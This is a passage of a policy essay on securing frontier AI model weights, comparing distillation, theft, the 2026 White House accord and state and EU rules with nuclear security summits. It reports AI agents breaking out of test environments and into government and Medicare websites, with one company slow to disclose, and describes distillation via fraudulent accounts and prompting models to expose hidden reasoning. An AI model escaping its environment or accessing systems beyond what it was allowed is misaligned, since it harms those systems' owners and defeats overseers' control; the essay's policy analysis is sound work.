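| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and customer service in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and coding in M2 |
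| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and agents in Step 4 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Reasoning |

The agencies say the companies hid their identities by using resellers, which pass on requests without showing who sent them. When an American company blocked one route, the requests automatically moved to another. In February, Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might have, so the company has to find the pattern across accounts.

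Distillation is also cheap. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable cost $50 per million output tokens, so a billion would cost $50,000 at the list price. GPT-4, a much older model, cost $78 million to train. The comparison understates the cost of distillation, since the buyer still has to train a model on the answers, but it shows why distillation is tempting.

### How good the evidence is

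The agencies' report does not include the account records behind the accusations, and some of its dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, before either of those models came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. One of the models the report lists for Moonshot, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that anyone can download.

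None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears".

A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, had answered a similar accusation from the White House in July. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 1 July, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about two weeks later. Xian joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", in a post quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). The short gap is a good argument against Kimi K3 being mostly a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for Fable 5's outputs, because developers often add such data late in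 training. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), developers also preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model, including Fable 5, its supposed teacher (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). Moonshot must have added something of its own to achieve that. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work therefore seems too strong, at least for Moonshot, but the more modest claim that they used it heavily is plausible.

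Whether this is theft is also disputed. Several experts quoted by Shen pointed out that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output, so distilling a model may break only the seller's terms of use. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), said that many American companies distil Chinese models. This claim has some basis, since the American developer Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. However, Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines did not need thousands of false accounts to use it.

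The agencies wrote that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than ordering them. Governments would still have to settle whether the Chinese government knew before they could work together against distillation. Nuclear security had no equivalent dispute, since no country at the summits claimed a right to another's plutonium.

### What a distilled copy lacks

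A thief with the weights has the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to test. The copy works as well as the original from the first day, and the thief can use it without knowing how to train models.

Distillation transfers only the abilities that the developer's questions draw out of the original model. The developer has to know which abilities it wants, already have a capable model to improve, and own or rent the chips to train it. The resulting model can resemble the original on the tasks in the training data and fall well short on others. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) paraphrases Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing in an April memo that such models "appear to match" American ones. The match may be only apparent, because a developer can choose its questions to suit the benchmarks.

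The answers also don't reveal how the original developer trained its model. They can reveal some of the model's reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer alone, so companies try to hide the intermediate steps. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of prompting models to write those steps out anyway. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), a flaw at OpenAI might also have made copied reasoning easier to use.

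A distilled copy of a model, like a stolen one, may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic argues that distillation is unlikely to preserve them. Whether the distilled copy has safeguards then depends on its developer, who could add them but may see no reason to.

The biggest practical difference is that outsiders can distil a model only if they can use it. When a company uses a model only for its own research, outsiders cannot collect its answers, but its weights and the methods behind it are already worth stealing.

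Defending a released model is awkward because the attacker is also a customer. The agencies recommend that companies give slightly worse answers to accounts they suspect, without telling them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers and would have no way of finding out. The agencies also want competing AI companies to share information about suspicious accounts, but SecureWorld notes that no established system exists for doing so.

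### How long a stolen model stays valuable

Most knowledge about AI spreads without anyone breaking a rule. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Engineers who change jobs are not allowed to take documents, but they keep what they have learned. Companies also publish some of their methods. DeepSeek, for example, released a technical report on V3, which is the source of the training cost that the American agencies call misleading.

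The lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones reflects how quickly algorithmic secrets spread, lawfully or not. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

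Once an equally good model is free to download, a stolen one is worth little. So a thief's advantage lasts roughly as long as the gap, plus the time left until release if the model is stolen before then. The table assumes that the gaps stay the same.

| When the thief gets the weights | Months ahead of open-weight models overall | Months ahead in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before release | about 9 | 12 to 13 |
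| On the day of release | about 3 | 6 to 7 |
| Three months after release | none | 3 to 4 |

This makes slow theft much less attractive. With a limit of one megabit a second, copying a terabyte would take three months. A thief who started on the day of release would finish just as an open-weight model caught up overall, though the stolen model would still be ahead in cybersecurity.

The figures are rough because they rest on test scores, and two models with the same score can differ a good deal in real work. The gap could also grow. If distillation is part of the reason Chinese models are so close behind, and American companies managed to stop it, stolen weights would stay valuable for longer. Chinese companies might also stop publishing their best weights.

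Three months can be enough to do lasting harm, too. A criminal group could use a stolen model to find unknown software flaws and exploit them before anyone fixed them. A model good enough at AI research could help a rival build its next model, so the benefit could last longer than three months. Even so, for a state whose companies are three months behind, the best things to steal are unreleased models and the methods for building them. A useful training method can give an advantage in every later model until others discover it.

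### Secrets and materials in nuclear security

Weapons-usable material keeps its value far longer. The HEU that police seized in Moldova in 2011 had become no less dangerous, though smugglers may have had it since the 1990s.

The congressional study cited by Bunn suggests that knowledge of how to build a crude bomb had spread long before the summits. Governments still kept weapon designs secret, but they could not rely on secrecy to stop terrorists, so they concentrated on securing uranium and plutonium.

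The summits gave some attention to information. Cann and colleagues list nuclear information security among the subjects of the 13 joint pledges made in Seoul in 2012. Each pledge applied only to the countries that chose to sign it, and neither China nor India had signed any joint pledge by early 2016.

Such a pledge had a limited but sensible purpose, because a plan of a plant's alarms and guard posts could help a thief get at the material even if everyone knew how to build a bomb. AI companies have similar information to protect, such as where they keep their weights and who can access them. But they also have to protect their methods, because a rival who has those methods needs no scarce material to build a better model, except perhaps computer chips.

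### Guarding the chips instead

Chips have several of the advantages that made nuclear material easier to control. They are physical objects that a manufacturer can count and a thief can't copy. Nearly everything in this section also requires them. A company that distils another's model needs chips to train its own, and the documents Ding stole were about making thousands of chips work together. Ding promised in an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai to help China reach "the international level" in computing power, which suggests he thought it was behind in that area.

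The American government already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but some chips still get through. In July a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed (Stan (2026), in *White House*). By December Huang had come to believe that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, PBS News reported from a Senate hearing. His testimony doesn't settle what Moonshot used. If the White House is right, the controls failed to stop the most impressive Chinese model of the summer.

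Chips also have many more legitimate users than HEU does. Ukraine could give up its uranium because its laboratories could work without it. No country with an AI industry would give up its chips, and thousands of ordinary businesses buy or rent them.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of about 15 chips with 192 gigabytes apiece, though a real system would need somewhat more. Chip controls can slow a state that wants to train frontier models or serve them to millions of people, but a criminal group could probably rent enough chips to run one stolen copy.

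## The 2026 White House accord and proposals for binding rules

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six American AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Donald Trump on how to control their most advanced models. Trump calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence"). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies' 2023 commitments included a promise to protect model weights, but the new accord apparently contains no such promise. The rules that do cover weights come from California and the European Union, and researchers have proposed stricter ones.

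### Four layers of control

The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 promise to protect model weights, did not sign.

The whole agreement fits on one page, with the signatures on another. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should set up four layers of control:

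- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the staff and the auditors.

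Large companies already check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The accord leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will later make these measures law.

Neither Mascellino's summary nor other press accounts mention a duty to protect weights from theft. The controls concern what the model itself might do. They should cover its cyber, biological and chemical risks and ensure that it doesn't break into other systems. This reflects incidents in the preceding months, when models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached systems outside their test environments.

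Some defences against a model escaping would also hinder a thief. An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment might copy weights to an outside server, and a limit on outgoing data would slow the agent as much as a human intruder. An auditor who looks for ways a model could escape may therefore find weaknesses that a spy could use, but would have little reason to check whether a foreign government could bribe an engineer or whether the data centre has enough guards.

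The administration had already mentioned theft in an executive order in June 2026. One of the order's aims is to protect American "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their latest models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency plays a central part in this. The agency knows a great deal about how states break into networks, so closer contact with it could help the companies, but showing the government a model early does not in itself protect the weights.

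The administration delayed the order and softened an earlier draft. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets both as signs of technology executives' influence. In August, officials met the leading companies at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the government is not publishing its rulebook. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it covers theft.

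### Deadlines for auditors and standards

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, met the companies and agreed on dates. SpaceX, which owns xAI, took xAI's place. The dates appear in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company should do |
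|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

These promises are easier to check than a promise to be "appropriately secure". If a company names its auditor, anyone can see that it has hired one. But a company can meet the December deadline before its auditor has examined anything, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so six companies could adopt six different ones.

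The December statement did not extend the accord to theft either. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House describing controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Critics say it creates only a moral duty. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that breaks its promise. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" but did not say what they would be.

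Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board had no members, timetable or defined powers when Görgen wrote, two days after the signing.

A recent case shows why it matters who gets the reports. In August, according to Görgen, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. It told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and left the case off a list of incidents it published a few days later. Under the accord, a company that discovered a theft of its weights would have to tell only its own board, and it might have even more reason to keep quiet, because the news would alarm investors and customers.

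The accord's defenders consider self-regulation the right approach. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Amodei was more reserved and told reporters it was only "a start". The day before signing, he had given the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks.

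Mitch and colleagues, in a 2025 RAND study, present the best case for self-regulation. Developers want to protect their intellectual property and reputation, and many have the money and skill to do so without government help. This argument is more convincing for theft than for many other AI risks, because the company itself loses something valuable. But Mitch and colleagues also point out that competition weakens this motive, especially if a company believes its rivals are not paying for the same security.

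Self-policing is also particularly weak against theft. When OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator, the company did not notice, but researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, did. Outsiders could find those intrusions because they happened on other people's systems, whereas a thief would copy weights inside the company's own network, where usually only the company can look.

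### What other industries do

Mitch and colleagues studied the rules that require private American organisations to protect dangerous or sensitive things. They count seven sets of rules, but their overview lists eight, which cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, other defence information, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025.

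They concluded that four elements matter most:

- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run the system;
- security requirements that set out what companies must do;
- ways to check compliance, such as audits and compulsory reports;
- means of enforcement, such as fines or the loss of a benefit.

Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. The accord is strongest on checking because it calls for outside auditors. But the auditors have no shared requirements to check against, no public body runs the system, and nobody can penalise a company for failing an audit.

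The study sets out four options for AI. Under one of them, government-enforced standards, Congress would create a new institute within the Department of Commerce. Developers of high-risk models would register them, submit a security plan and wait for the institute to inspect and approve it. Government hackers would test their defences, and the institute could order corrections, impose rising fines or suspend a company's operations.

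A milder option would use the government's buying power. A company would need to meet security standards before federal agencies could use its models, and could lose its authorisation if it later fell short of them. This would extend an existing programme for cloud services. The requirement would apply only to companies that want federal customers, and very strict standards might deter those companies.

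Alternatively, the industry could run its own certification scheme. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules, pass outside audits and appear in a public register. The consortium could withdraw a developer's certificate and announce the reason.

The fourth option keeps self-regulation and adds government help. Officials could share intelligence about attackers, test a company's defences or help it vet staff, but the company would decide what security to adopt.

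| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried any of the four options on AI developers. The top rating for government standards assumes that Congress would give the new institute strong powers. Mitch and colleagues warn against treating the older systems as models, because some of their features came from political bargaining. Philanthropic gifts paid for the study, including one from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risks. RAND says its donors have no influence on its findings.

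The accord falls between self-regulation and certification. It could move closer to certification if the companies create the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing since July. Görgen reports that its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that its founders plan to launch it by early 2027, and that it would define how companies report incidents. Nobody yet knows how the body would fit with the accord.

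An industry scheme can be strict if companies can't do business without it. Shops that accept payment cards follow the card industry's security standard because the card networks can impose fines or cut them off. AI developers similarly depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing. Nvidia could, for example, make good weight security a condition of sale. But that would mean turning away its own customers, and the accord doesn't call for such a condition.

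### A licence to hold bomb material

The United States no longer relies on owners' self-interest to protect weapons-usable material. A private company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold such material. The commission's strictest rules begin at 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kg of plutonium.

The NRC tells the company what kind of attack its plant must be able to defeat. For theft, this includes a well-trained, armed group with help from an insider. The plant has to keep the material behind several barriers, count it regularly, search people on their way out and have armed guards ready to respond. NRC inspectors check all this. In the 1960s, NUMEC could agree to the government's suggestions and then ignore them, but today the commission can fine a company that ignores its rules or take away its licence, without which the plant has to stop work.

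Licensing has its own weaknesses. It depends on a regulator willing to be strict, and the NRC is now phasing out the mock attacks it stages at power stations. For AI, the regulator would also have to decide which models need a licence. Mitch and colleagues suggest sorting models by the computing power used to train them. That threshold would need frequent revision because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, whereas five kilograms of uranium-235 is as dangerous now as it was in 1970.

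Foreign governments pose a greater difficulty. American regulations do not require the owner of a nuclear power station to build in defences against an attack by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. That defence is the US government's job. If Congress copied this exemption for model weights, companies would not have to defend against the most dangerous thieves. If it didn't, they would have to do so, which RAND considered impossible in 2024.

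Mitch and colleagues include protection against states among the goals of their strictest option. A workable version would probably have to divide the work between companies and the government. Companies could be responsible for defences within their power, such as keeping few copies of the weights and limiting outgoing data, while the government supplied intelligence and tested those defences. Some of that government help appears only in the study's self-regulation option, but a regulator could offer it too.

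### What the law already requires

American criminal law mostly focuses on punishing thieves, such as Linwei Ding, who can be imprisoned for stealing trade secrets. It does not specify how owners must guard those secrets, but it gives companies a modest reason to protect them, since information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

In January 2025 the Biden administration came closer to a direct federal rule when it restricted exports of the most powerful unpublished weights and set security conditions for some foreign data centres that would hold them. That May, just before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it.

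The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the infrastructure it runs on. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows fines from August 2026 of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet this duty. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including company insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. Security against these attackers roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3. The code also lists protections for weights, such as encryption, a register of every place the company stores them, and checks on staff.

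The code sensibly exempts a model that is less capable than some open-weight model. But open-weight models are only about three months behind, so the code might not require a company to protect its weights for long after release. The exemption would be risky if regulators compared only general ability, because open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes by insiders and outsiders. Unlike the White House commitments, the law makes a company's written promises enforceable, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less, and the law sets no minimum level of security.

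The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is very little for a company like Anthropic, which was seeking a valuation of more than $2 trillion in September. The European fines are a more serious deterrent.

The rules differ most in what a company has to report after a theft:

| Rule | What the company must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear licence | Any theft or loss of the material | NRC | 1 hour after discovery |
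| EU code of practice | A serious security breach involving the model, including theft of its weights | The EU's AI Office | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that causes death or injury | The state's emergency services office | 15 days |
| White House accord | No specific duty to report theft | Its own board committee | No deadline |

The condition in California's law leaves a serious gap. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model and used it quietly for research might never injure anyone, so the company would not have to report the theft under SB 53. If the stolen model did cause harm, the company might not find out that its weights were the cause.

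New York's legislature passed a broader rule in the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have required companies to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if it indicated an increased risk of serious harm, even if no one had yet been harmed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after lawmakers agreed to amend it to match California's law more closely. The same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflicted with national policy and challenge them in court.

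## Which summit mechanisms would work for model weights

The laws that cover model weights leave most of the detail to companies, so protecting the weights will depend heavily on voluntary promises for some time. The nuclear summits used several mechanisms to get governments to make such promises and keep them, but each mechanism depended on a condition that may not hold for AI.

| Mechanism | What it relied on | Does AI meet the condition? |
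|---|---|---|
| Leaders' deadlines | A host whom other leaders wanted to please, and projects that needed only a signature | Partly: there are plenty of meetings and ready projects, but no host has asked for specific steps on weights |
| Individual pledges | Steps a country could take alone without falling behind | Yes for cheap measures, no for expensive ones |
| Joint pledges | A willing group, with no veto for the rest | Yes, if companies can check on one another |
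| Progress reports | Leaders who would soon meet again | Partly: companies publish documents, but rarely have to answer for them on a fixed date |
| Peer review | Visitors with no wish to steal what they saw | Not between rivals, though outside auditors could take their place |
| Removal of material | Owners who no longer needed it, and material that can't be copied | No, but companies can keep fewer copies |
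| Outside funding | A rich government that gained from security abroad | Partly: the leading companies have money but need other kinds of help |
| Independent scoring | Published rules and countable facts | Not yet, because companies publish too little |
| Standing contact group | Senior officials who kept coming | Unclear, and it failed for nuclear security too |

### Dates, hosts and ready projects

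Leaders already meet often enough to set deadlines for AI. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would make four meetings in eight months, as many as the nuclear process had in six years.

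Larger gatherings are just as common. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a UN dialogue in Geneva for all 193 member states, two other global meetings, and Chinese preparations for events in Shanghai. With so many events, a minister who has nothing to announce at one can wait for the next.

Size is a problem too. According to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?*, written as the New Delhi summit opened, that summit was unlikely to make much progress on international governance, and smaller and regional meetings had better prospects. The nuclear summits support this view. Joint pledges needed only a willing group, and many participants thought they produced the most substantive commitments, according to CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*. A meeting on model weights could include the most important people and still be small, because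 a handful of companies own nearly all the models worth stealing.

The harder condition to meet is a host who wants something specific. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That makes a treaty unlikely for now. But a voluntary pledge isn't regulation, and Trump has already got six chief executives to sign one. The executives also have good reasons to please a president whose government controls chip exports and buys their products.

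The ready projects also exist. Before the 2010 summit, American officials drew up a wish list for each country. They could draw up a similar list for each AI company, using RAND's list of defences and the draft SL5 standard. They might ask one company to set up an insider threat programme and another to hire an auditor for its data centres. So far, the White House has asked all six companies for the same general controls, which apparently don't cover theft.

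### What it costs to go first

Tobey attributes the success of the national pledges to the participants' incentives. A state that secured its own material became somewhat safer even if nobody else acted, and going first didn't put it at much of a disadvantage. Tobey contrasts this with arms control, trade and carbon emissions, where a country that acts alone may weaken its defences or its exporters.

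Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that securing its material is worth 6 to a country and costs it 2, measured from 0 when neither it nor its neighbour secures anything. It gains 4 whatever the neighbour does. (It would also gain something from the neighbour's security, which the example leaves out.)

An AI company has a rival selling much the same product. Suppose strict security is again worth 6 to the company but slows its research, a loss of 4. If the rival doesn't adopt strict security too, the company loses another 5 in customers and progress. If both secure their weights, each gains 6 − 4 = 2. A company that secures its weights alone ends up with 6 − 4 − 5 = −3.

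It also matters how much a company gains by staying lax while its rival slows down. The table covers a small gain of 1 and a large gain of 5.

| What the company or country does | Its payoff if the other secures | Its payoff if the other stays lax |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: secures | 4 | 4 |
| Nuclear: stays lax | 0 | 0 |
| AI: secures | 2 | −3 |
| AI: stays lax, small gain | 1 | 0 |
| AI: stays lax, large gain | 5 | 0 |

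With the small gain, a company prefers to be secure if its rival is secure (a payoff of 2 rather than 1) and lax if its rival is lax (0 rather than −3). A joint pledge can then hold without penalties, but by these numbers a company should join only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to comply. At exactly 75%, both choices yield 0.75 on average. A competitor's announcement may not be convincing enough, but an independent auditor's report might be.

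With the large gain, each company does better by staying lax whatever the other does. Both end up with 0, although both could have had 2. A pledge would then work only if breaking it carried a penalty of more than 3. A subsidy of more than 3 for keeping it would work equally well, which is one argument for public funding.

Tobey's claim holds up fairly well for nuclear security, but if governments gained 4 by acting alone, they should have acted without any summits. Many probably didn't because they didn't believe in the danger, as Holgate suspected. A government that values security at 1 instead of 6 loses 1 by acting, and may act only if it gets something else in return, such as a meeting with Obama. So although no country had to wait for the others, the summits gave unconvinced governments a reason to act.

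Whether individual pledges would work for AI depends on the security measure. Keeping fewer copies of the weights and watching for disloyal staff are small burdens, and a rival gains little by skipping them. The nuclear numbers fit these measures, so individual pledges should work. Isolated networks and the other measures at SL4 and SL5 slow research enough for the AI numbers to apply. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its policy, where it firmly commits to keeping its existing protections but only recommends SL4.

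Nobody has measured whether the gain from staying lax is closer to 1 or to 5. The gain is smaller if theft is likely, since a company soon shares its lead with whoever steals its weights. It is larger if a few months' lead decides which company dominates the market, as some companies seem to believe.

### One careless company

Supporters of the nuclear summits could point out that countries kept more than 90% of their first pledges. A similar rate among AI companies could be badly misleading. Suppose six companies have equally good models. Five of them each run a 2% risk of having their weights stolen in a given year, and the sixth runs a 30% risk. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − (0.98⁵ × 0.70), or about 37%.

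If the sixth company cut its risk to 2%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 11%. If the other five instead halved their risks to 1%, the chance would still be about 33%. Five of the six companies would then have kept their pledge, a compliance rate of 83%, but most of the danger would remain.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that a theft from one company doesn't change the chance of a theft from another. This isn't quite true, because companies use the same chips and much of the same software, so one unknown flaw could expose several at once. If each company's own risk stayed the same, this overlap would lower the chance of at least one theft, though not below 30%, and make multiple thefts more likely. Thieves also choose their targets, so when five companies improve their defences, the sixth becomes more attractive and its 30% risk may rise.

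Nuclear thieves could also target the weakest site, but they would get only the material stored there. If the leading companies' models have similar capabilities, a thief who copies one model gets most of what the other five companies are protecting.

The group does not need to include every company, because one whose models are no better than the best open-weight models has little in its weights worth stealing. The organisers of a pledge could invite only companies whose models are better than that, much as the White House in 2010 invited countries that held nearly all the bomb material. The six signatories of the accord are a reasonable start, but any developer outside it with an unreleased model near the frontier could be the easiest target for thieves.

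### Reports, scores and inspections

Governments reported on their nuclear pledges every two years, which is far too slow for model weights because open-weight models can overtake a stolen model within months. Reports every six months would be more useful. Unlike the nuclear reports, they should also cover a few fixed questions, such as how many people can read the complete weights and when somebody last tested the limits on outgoing data.

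Independent scoring also requires companies to answer a common set of questions. Several organisations already have workable methods for grading AI companies, and with those answers they could probably produce something like NTI's nuclear index within a year. It would share that index's main fault, which is that good rules can earn a high score even when people don't follow them.

Inspections are needed to check what states report about themselves. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security agreements and concluded that verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention relied on states' own reports, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, and the inspected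 member cannot refuse.

Inspections, however, can reveal trade secrets. The United States rejected one plan for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have exposed companies' proprietary information. AI companies have even more reason to worry about this. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Google's servers could learn algorithmic secrets even without taking notes.

Nuclear-style peer review therefore doesn't work between competitors. An independent auditor could review each company's defences instead, and the accord already requires each company to hire one. Government specialists could also test the defences. If they published only a pass or fail on each question, the public would still learn more than it did from the nuclear missions, and a thief would learn very little.

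### Fewer copies, and other people's money

Removing nuclear material produced the summits' most solid results, but it has no real equivalent for model weights. A company needs its best model too much to delete it, and even if it did, nobody could prove that no other copy existed.

The nearest substitute is to reduce the number of copies of the weights and the number of sites that hold them. A company could promise to go from, say, twelve sites to three, and an auditor could check this against the company's own register. This has some of the appeal of counting kilograms of nuclear material, because the promise has a number and a clear point of completion. But an auditor can confirm the copies on the register more easily than rule out others, and the number can rise again when a new data centre opens, so the audit would have to be repeated.

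Outside funding worked because the United States gained from better security in other countries and could afford to pay for it. The leading AI companies hardly need grants, but they lack help that money alone doesn't buy, such as warnings from intelligence agencies and thorough checks on staff. Public money makes more sense for defences that cost more than a company can justify to its shareholders, especially at SL5.

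A subsidy also makes sense for the weakest link. In the example with six companies, helping the one with a 30% risk does far more good than helping any of the others. The US government paid for uranium removals from poorer countries for much the same reason. The obvious candidate would be a smaller developer with a good model but few security staff. Its richer competitors might object, but their case would be weak if they were also relying on its weights not being stolen.

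A standing contact group would be easy to set up, and the accord already commits its signatories to regular meetings on standards. The nuclear group failed because senior officials stopped coming. AI companies have an advantage because their security chiefs deal with attacks all the time and don't need a summit to keep their attention on the problem. The group could also include people who have run nuclear peer reviews. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes two online meetings in 2025 between nuclear security experts and AI developers, who had had very little contact before. Those meetings were about whether AI could help somebody steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant, so protecting the models themselves would be a new subject.

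### When the thief is at the table

None of these changes deals with the most serious difference. Every government at the nuclear summits had something to lose if terrorists got a bomb. The most capable thieves of model weights work for governments, and an agreement that includes both leading AI powers would include a government suspected of theft.

The two governments hardly hide their distrust. In September, the United States proposed an AI warning system to China twelve days after US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, returned from Shenzhen and described an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. China has reason to be suspicious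 too. Former American officials have defended the safety talks as a way for Washington to learn about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials who read that defence are unlikely to want American experts inspecting a Chinese laboratory.

The two governments could get around this problem by promising action only against criminals and terrorists, whom both fear. Bessent proposed something like this after the Beijing summit in May, with the two countries agreeing on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). In the same period, Lawder of Reuters quoted him as saying that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead of China.

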